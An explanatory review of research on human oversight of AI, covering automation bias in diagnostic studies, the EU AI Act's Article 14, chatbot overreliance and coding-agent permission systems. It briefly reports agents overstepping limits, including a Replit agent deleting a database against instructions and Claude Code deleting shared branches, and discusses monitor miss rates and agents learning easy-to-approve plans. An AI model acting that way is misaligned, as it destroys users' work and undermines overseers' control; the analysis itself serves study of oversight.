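Letting users correct an AI can reduce their trust in it, although Afroogh and colleagues favour more interaction of this kind. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to check an AI that located objects in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes it drew around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Believing that the AI was learning from their corrections made no difference. The effect disappeared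 when people adjusted which words best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting mistakes by hand probably makes them more memorable, so designers who add this feature could replace overtrust with distrust.

Designers can often give users a direct way to check an answer without explaining the model. For the eye-screening device, Nahar and colleagues mention reference images of the disease at each stage, which patients could compare with their own scan. The comparison would take seconds and require no knowledge of machine learning. Patients might well notice if the device had graded a healthy eye as severely diseased, but probably not if it had confused two neighbouring grades.

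## A failing heart-sound classifier: physicians were expected to notice

Besides checking individual answers, hospitals that use AI for diagnosis need someone to notice when a system that was usually right starts to go wrong, whether from a technical fault, bad inputs, a cyberattack or a change in the patients it sees. That job often falls to the physicians who use the system. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians can do it. The researchers made a heart-sound classifier fail while people were relying on it.

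### Forty recordings

Schlicker and colleagues call all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, who work under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using two visual displays of each sound and the AI's classification. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. Its sensitivity, the share of abnormal sounds it detected, was 97 percent, and its specificity, the share of normal sounds it classified as normal, was 89 percent. The researchers based these figures on published results for this kind of AI, but they edited the AI's classifications by hand and so controlled every mistake.

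The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order. The AI was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the verdict. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which had reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help here too.

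Participants' final answers averaged 81 percent accuracy in the first block and 58 percent in the last. Some participants also gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict. Those first answers did not get significantly worse, even when the pictures no longer matched the sounds, so fatigue or harder recordings can't easily explain the drop. In each of the last three blocks, people did worse with the AI than without it.

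After the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) reported the decline.

Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's verdict gave no protection. In the last block, people who did so ended with 52 percent of answers right, against 65 percent for those who saw the verdict first. Because the AI was always wrong in that block, it agreed with people only when their first answer was wrong, and following it could only lower their scores. The 13-point gap is uncertain, because individual scores varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. It is safe to conclude that cognitive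 forcing failed to help, but not that it does harm.

### Doubting oneself first

Participants rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell from block to block, although the answers were no less accurate. Confidence had clearly fallen by the third block, but trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led people to question their own judgement before the AI's.

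Deferring to the AI would have been reasonable at the start. Suppose a physician is right on 75 percent of recordings, believes the AI is right on 96 percent, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. The physician should expect the AI to be right and themselves wrong on 0.96 × 0.25 = 24 percent of recordings, and the reverse on 0.04 × 0.75 = 3 percent. When they disagree, the odds are therefore 8 to 1 that the AI is right, as long as its accuracy stays at 96 percent.

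Once the AI starts to fail, the main thing that changes for this physician is how often they disagree with it.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in 10 recordings | Disagreements in which the physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96 percent, as advertised | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 90 percent | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 60 percent | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 percent | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 0 percent | 7.5 | 7.5 |

More disagreement could mean that the AI has got worse or that the physician has, and as Schlicker and colleagues describe the trials, they gave no feedback to show which. Counting disagreements would not have helped much at first, because even with an AI that works as advertised, this physician would see five or more in about 10% of blocks of ten. Seven or more would occur in less than 1% of blocks, so a careful count would have exposed the failure by the end, though probably few people keep one.

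The evidence that self-doubt came first is limited. Over the whole experiment, confidence in the final answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The researchers also measured confidence ten times per block and trust only twice, so a drop in confidence was easier to detect early. The better evidence is that people lost confidence in their unaided answers even though those answers were as good as before.

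The study's design limits how far the results apply to a clinic. Nearly half of the participants reported no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. The researchers can't separate the effects of the mismatched pictures and the AI's mistakes in the last block. Few real classifiers would get worse so fast, and gradual drift would not make one wrong every time, though a software fault that swapped the labels "normal" and "abnormal" could make it wrong almost every time.

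Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results. More information might well make physicians rely less on the AI. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners up to 90 seconds to review a patient's history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging before an AI suggested a diagnosis of lung disease. Their accuracy was 97.5 percent with a reliable AI and 95.5 percent with an unreliable one. That is a much smaller loss, but the scores were so close to perfect that the cases may have been easy enough to diagnose without advice.

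### Two goals for oversight

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for successful human oversight. The person and the AI together must either do better than the AI alone or do at least as well as the person would unaided. A hospital needs to meet the first standard to justify keeping a physician involved, and the second to justify introducing the AI.

Outperforming the AI is hard when the AI is good, and outperforming one's own unaided accuracy is hard when the AI is bad. In the first block of heart sounds, participants scored 81 percent with an AI that scored 90 percent, so they would have done better by copying it. In the later blocks they outscored the AI but fell below their own unaided accuracy. Outscoring the AI meant little in the last block, where it got every case wrong and participants scored 58 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

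Many studies cannot show whether a physician adds anything to an AI because they don't report how the AI performs alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86 percent reported positive results. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported the AI's performance alone. They also cite an earlier analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that it was uncommon for a clinician using AI to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

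### Cancers that the AI missed

Interpreting heart sounds is a side skill for many doctors. Breast screening is a stricter test of expertise because its radiologists read mammograms for a living. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a suggestion presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

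When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent among the inexperienced, 25 percent among the moderately experienced and 46 percent among the very experienced. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions that these figures can't be applied directly to practice, because the suggestions were simulated.

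A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI and its real mistakes. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, in which the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

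The readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed fell from 71 percent to 39 percent, even though the images were the same each time. The readers also moved their gaze slightly less over those images, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the cases the AI had wrongly marked when they had its help, but only 21 percent without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one healthy woman's mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI, although the AI had marked three areas. It had scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and such low scores may have reassured the readers.

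Readers can examine and dismiss a false alarm, but when the software misses a cancer, the screen looks like that of a healthy patient. The researchers therefore advise vendors to prioritize reducing misses over reducing false alarms. The obvious way to do that is to mark more areas, but this would slow readers down. They took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

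Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 ratings either way.

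People can also reach the right judgement and then fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging were given some wrong estimates of patients' risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. This is a difficulty for cognitive forcing, which relies on an independent judgement to protect the decision that follows.

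### A screening trial in which AI helped

None of this means that AI support makes screening worse. The best evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Earlier results showed 44 percent less reading work and 29 percent more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

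The final analysis covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it did, since the data were compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

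The trial and the eye-tracking experiment are compatible, because automation bias can be severe whenever the AI is wrong and still do little damage overall if the AI is seldom wrong. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten, and the missing mark lowers radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers by 32 points, as it did for Taib and colleagues' readers. That lowers sensitivity over all cancers by 3.2 points. The programme still detects more cancers overall if the AI's marks raise sensitivity on the other nine tenths by more than about 3.6 points.

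The heart-sound experiment removed that proviso. The Swedish trial did not make the AI malfunction, so it did not measure how quickly radiologists would notice a malfunction. A fault that gave cancers low risk scores could be especially harmful in this arrangement, because fewer radiologists would read those images and they would have no marks to guide them.

The table applies the two standards to these results.

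| Study and condition | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as people alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, AI 90 percent accurate (Schlicker and colleagues) | No | Apparently |
| Heart sounds, AI 60 percent accurate or worse (Schlicker and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Cancers the AI missed (Taib and colleagues) | Yes, since the AI found none | No |
| Healthy cases the AI wrongly marked (Taib and colleagues) | Yes, since the AI cleared none | Yes |
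| Swedish screening trial (Gommers and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes |

### The same mark with a different label

People in all these experiments received advice from a machine, so we can't tell whether they would have deferred to a colleague just as much. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, compared the two sources of advice with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise and a list that labelled each of its five answers correct or incorrect. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the exercise 5 out of 10, and told others that an AI had. This mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one and deserved a 2, depending on the teacher.

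When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had given the harsh one. After adjusting for differences among the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points (22 percent) larger. When the mark was too generous, believing it came from an AI made no significant difference. Younger, more highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

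Goulas and colleagues attribute the deference mainly to teachers seeing the harsh AI as able and, to a lesser extent, responsible. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or generous. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

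In the same experiment, teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the fair one. The harsh mark was 3 points off, and the answers were already labelled for them. Most of the failure to correct the mark therefore had nothing to do with AI. People seem reluctant to move far from an answer that is already on the page, and a hospital that replaced its AI with a second doctor's opinion would still have this problem.

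### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns the assumption that people will notice into a legal requirement. Article 14 of the act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

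- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of possible automation bias, which the act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 is unusual for a law in naming a psychological bias, but it requires the provider to *enable* people to oversee the system and sets no test of whether they succeed. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had much of what Article 14 lists. They knew the AI's sensitivity and specificity, had visual displays to help them judge each sound, and could override any of its classifications. Most still did not notice that the AI was failing.

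Remaining aware of automation bias may help somewhat. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93 percent of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82 percent of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24 and 21 percent, did not differ significantly. A warning may therefore make people readier to notice mistakes without giving them a much better sense of how far to trust the system, which an overseer needs to tell an ordinary error from a breakdown.

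The act also leaves open which of the two goals oversight should meet. The aim in Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A manufacturer could show that physicians do better with its classifier than without it, and a regulator could use the same trial to reply that physicians with the classifier do worse than the classifier alone. Standards or guidance would have to specify which comparison to use before anyone could say that a product had passed.

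In the law's defence, the act also sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and monitoring after sale, and treats the oversight in Article 14 as a measure against the risks that remain. Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to be the physician treating the patient. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to catch a malfunction, because they can follow a system's output across many patients.

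Hospitals would have to track the right measure, however. A simple monitor might count how many recordings the AI calls abnormal, but in the heart-sound experiment that number hardly changed as the AI failed. It went from six in ten to seven, then six, then five, because false alarms offset the murmurs the AI missed. A hospital would have learned more by comparing the AI's classifications with confirmed diagnoses, or with physicians' judgments made before they saw the AI's. For the imaginary physician who is right 75 percent of the time, disagreements with the AI would rise from about 27 in 100 recordings to 45 when the AI's accuracy dropped to 60 percent. One physician might dismiss extra disagreements over ten recordings as a bad day, but a hospital that pooled 100 recordings would be unlikely to miss the increase. Asking physicians to judge first may therefore be worth the extra time,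 even if it doesn't make any one of them better at resisting the AI.

Article 14 requires organisations to have at least two competent people separately verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before acting on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The article contains no such rule for diagnosis.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, legislators moved the original dates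 of August 2026 and August 2027 because the necessary technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready.

Most diagnostic AI falls under the later date, because it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Article 14 may never apply to it directly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the act. The requirements for high-risk AI would then no longer apply to them directly, as another law firm, Osborne Clarke, points out. The Digital Omnibus did not make that change, but the separate revision of the EU's medical device rules still could.

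## Chatbots and AI agents: users are expected to check the work

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had medical training and knew how accurate the AI was supposed to be. Companies that run chatbots expect similar checking from anyone who types a question. A chatbot uses a large language model, a program that writes answers using patterns learned from vast amounts of text. Some answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Companies usually put a short notice near the text box, warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and asking users to check important information.

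A notice to check a chatbot's answers protects people only if they read it, can tell which answers need checking, and have the skill and time to check them. Air Canada's chatbot once gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. To catch the mistake, the customer would have had to search the site for a second answer to a question that seemed settled. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, recount that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible.

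### Does the notice work?

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A general notice that answers may be wrong is meant to encourage doubt. But trust and reliance can differ, and people may use an answer they doubt because checking it would take too long.

In the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of any remedy. In one experiment, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how they responded to its advice. In another, countermeasures that focused on the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of its specific false statements.

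Making the notice more prominent may not help either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with no notice, a small one, a bold one, or one at the top. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the notice's influence at 3.40 when it was bold and 3.12 when there was none, a difference that could be due to chance. People apparently reported being moderately influenced by a notice they had not seen, so the ratings are poor evidence about any notice. One participant commented that the notice made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Designers who add a warning presumably don't expect this reaction, but a single comment can't show how common it is.

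Specific warnings look more promising than the same sentence under every answer, because they show users what to check. A user who knows that a chatbot often invents page numbers, for example, knows to look them up. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task.

### How an answer sounds

People also judge an answer by its wording. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the tool less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

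Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People's confidence matched the model's accuracy better once the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how certain the model was.

Links to sources can help because they make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. But the benefit depends on people opening the links, and some take citations alone as a sign that an answer is accurate.

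A chatbot's stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and gives its confidence as 90 percent every time. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but the user can't tell which ten answers are wrong. A second chatbot also gets 90 right, but it gives 95 percent confidence for 80 answers, 76 of them right, and 70 percent for the other 20, 14 of them right. A user who checks only the 20 lower-confidence answers will find 6 of the 10 mistakes. Checking 20 of the first chatbot's answers at random would find about 2.

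More capable models do not necessarily make checking much easier. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from a 24-month period on two sets of tasks. They measured whether each model behaved consistently, coped with small changes and could predict its own failures. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, although users also have less reason to check a more accurate chatbot.

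### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

People can avoid mistakes by saying that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model almost always got them wrong.

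When people were not paid for accuracy, those with the AI answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

The fourth experiment, with 843 people, also tested whether money would make them more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Each share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the other two columns.

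| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28 percent | 32 percent | 40 percent |
| AI, no payment | 11 percent | 2 percent | 87 percent |
| No AI, payment | 27 percent | 41 percent | 32 percent |
| AI, payment | 16 percent | 8 percent | 76 percent |

The AI gave people something to say when they had no idea, but it must also have led some to drop answers they would otherwise have got right, because the share of right answers fell from 28 to 11 percent. Under the payment rule, the average person would lose about 3 cents over six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it, although anyone could avoid a loss by declining every question. Payment led people to consult the AI less often, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. In the final experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and people again almost stopped declining to answer.

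Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has good reason to believe it about a film, and three newer models the researchers tried were often right on every question but the hardest. The fall to 9.2 percent therefore shows how much bad advice can lower accuracy, but doesn't estimate how chatbots affect it in everyday use. The drop in "I don't know" answers may be more general, but nobody has yet tested whether it is as large when the AI is usually right.

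### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, used questions that people could solve for themselves, each with an answer that seemed obvious but was wrong. In a classic example of this kind of question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants were given a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and give the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time.

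In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions each. People without the chatbot got 46 percent right, while those with access to it got 71 percent right when its answer was right and 32 percent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77 percent versus 65), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

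Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing a task to a tool such as a calculator. In their analysis, however, they classified anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, and anyone who rejected it and answered correctly as having offloaded. They therefore inferred a state of mind from a result, the same weakness critics find in "complacency".

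The 80 percent figure also overstates how often the chatbot misled people. It gave a wrong answer that many people think of first, and those working alone were wrong 54 percent of the time. Because participants did not answer before consulting the chatbot, nobody can tell how many would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 percent is better evidence of harm.

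In a second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question also reduced accuracy from 52 to 39 percent among people with access to the chatbot. A third experiment added payment for right answers and immediate feedback on each answer. People then rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time instead of 20, and followed its right answers slightly more often, 92 percent instead of 88. They became much better at telling good advice from bad, with d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rising from about 0.3 to 1.2. But everyday users rarely learn within seconds whether an answer was right, so a chatbot company can't easily copy this remedy.

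### One request for permission

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its mistakes can do damage before anyone reads its final report. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database despite instructions forbidding it. Developers therefore often have agents ask permission before acting.

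Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the AI company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and it may be stored on the programmer's own computer, a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

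If the agent asks first, the user sees a line or two of code and a choice between approving and refusing. To judge the request properly, they would need to know:

- whether the command affects the shared server;
- which branches match the pattern, and whether any belong to colleagues;
- whether those branches contain work that exists nowhere else;
- whether anyone could restore them afterwards.

An experienced programmer can work out the first of these by reading the command. To find out the others, they would have to look through the branches themselves, which they were using the agent to avoid. Woods's engineer had the same trouble with the chip-design program that left five wires unconnected.

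The user also faces many such requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. An agent that asked for permission every two minutes would make 600 requests in that time. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and each request took 30 seconds to judge properly, the user would spend more than eight hours on checks for every dangerous request. Nearly every quick approval turns out fine, so the user comes to see reading the requests as a waste of time. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

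### How often people approve

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a careful reader would also approve harmless requests. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they review plans more closely than permission requests, although they may reject a plan just to improve it.

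Anthropic tested users' attention by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline fits approval fatigue, though testers who went through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

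The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it let through. Using both would have stopped 943, so the human check added about half a percentage point. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the software seem to have been especially hard for people to catch as well.

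Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic described it at the time as no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

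Many users had already stopped reviewing the agent's actions. By June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Designers who require approval for every step assume that people will tolerate the interruptions, but many remove the safeguard.

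### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of AI agents weakens the human oversight it depends on. Agents are flexible, so developers can't test everything an agent might do, and people have to judge some actions as they happen. That takes attention, critical judgement, knowledge of what the agent has done so far, and skill in the task. Using agents gives people less practice in all of these. As an agent does more alone, its user becomes less prepared to correct it, which extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to anyone who delegates work to an agent.

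AI agents pose a danger that a chemical plant does not, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. A tired user who accepts any confident, readable plan would then be rewarding the agent for plans that are easy to approve. Over time, the agent could produce smoother summaries that users check even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

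For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. Some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Some also took an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The interviews show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers.

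Breaks would help with attention lost during a session, but not with skill lost over months. Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from systems that are not agents. Shaw and Nave cite Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Patients or workloads may also have changed, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

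People who are still learning may never acquire the skill they need to check the work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised maths with a standard chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or no AI. The standard chatbot improved students' practice results but made it harder for them to learn. The experiment used a GPT-4-generation model, which is now old, but a better model would not obviously give students more practice.

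The way an AI helps may also affect whether people notice later mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people relied increasingly on systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite brain recordings showing reduced connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. These recordings are weak evidence of lasting harm, since anyone who hands over a task is likely to think less about it at the time.

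### Six kinds of support

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them:

- **Strategic friction** makes people think before they approve. They might record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design** saves people's attention for choices that need human judgement. An agent might finish a whole piece of work and present the changes together.
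- **Behavioural monitoring** looks for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. An organisation can also plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Training and exercises** include doing the work regularly without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling** covers breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- **Role design** gives oversight to people who understand the work, do not gain from approving it, and have no output targets that punish them for taking time.

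Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents. Recording a decision first is a form of cognitive forcing, which helped in the experiment with meals but not in the one with heart sounds. Friction would also make approval fatigue worse if an agent imposed it on hundreds of requests a day, so decision design would need to reduce the number of requests first.

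Planted errors are the most useful of the proposals for testing a designer's assumption, because real dangers are too rare to show whether someone is paying attention. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of planted errors would almost never miss five in a row, while one who catches 14 percent would miss five in a row nearly half the time. But employers could use the scores to judge staff, who might learn to spot the planted errors and little else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures.

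They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it does not mean that experience can't help.

### Intervening instead of approving

Experienced users supervise agents differently from newer ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts.

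Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent, not stopped overseeing it. This is plausible because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, and so has less need to interrupt. But only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And a count of interruptions leaves out the times when someone should have interrupted but didn't.

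Approval requests are also only one opportunity for oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers setting limits before an agent started, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. Planning may be an especially good time to involve the user, because a plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants and has to be read only once. "Delete old branches from the shared server" is much easier to question than the command that does it. The user still needs some assurance that the agent will follow the plan.

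Asking users less often could also make each request more worth reading. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. On Anthropic's earlier figures, the automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions and misses 17 percent of dangerous ones, so it would stop about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. If the agent asked the user about only those 48, one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. About two dangerous actions would go ahead unseen, but if Anthropic's testers had been asked about every action, they would have approved nine or all ten of the dangerous ones, at the rate Anthropic found after 50 or more requests.

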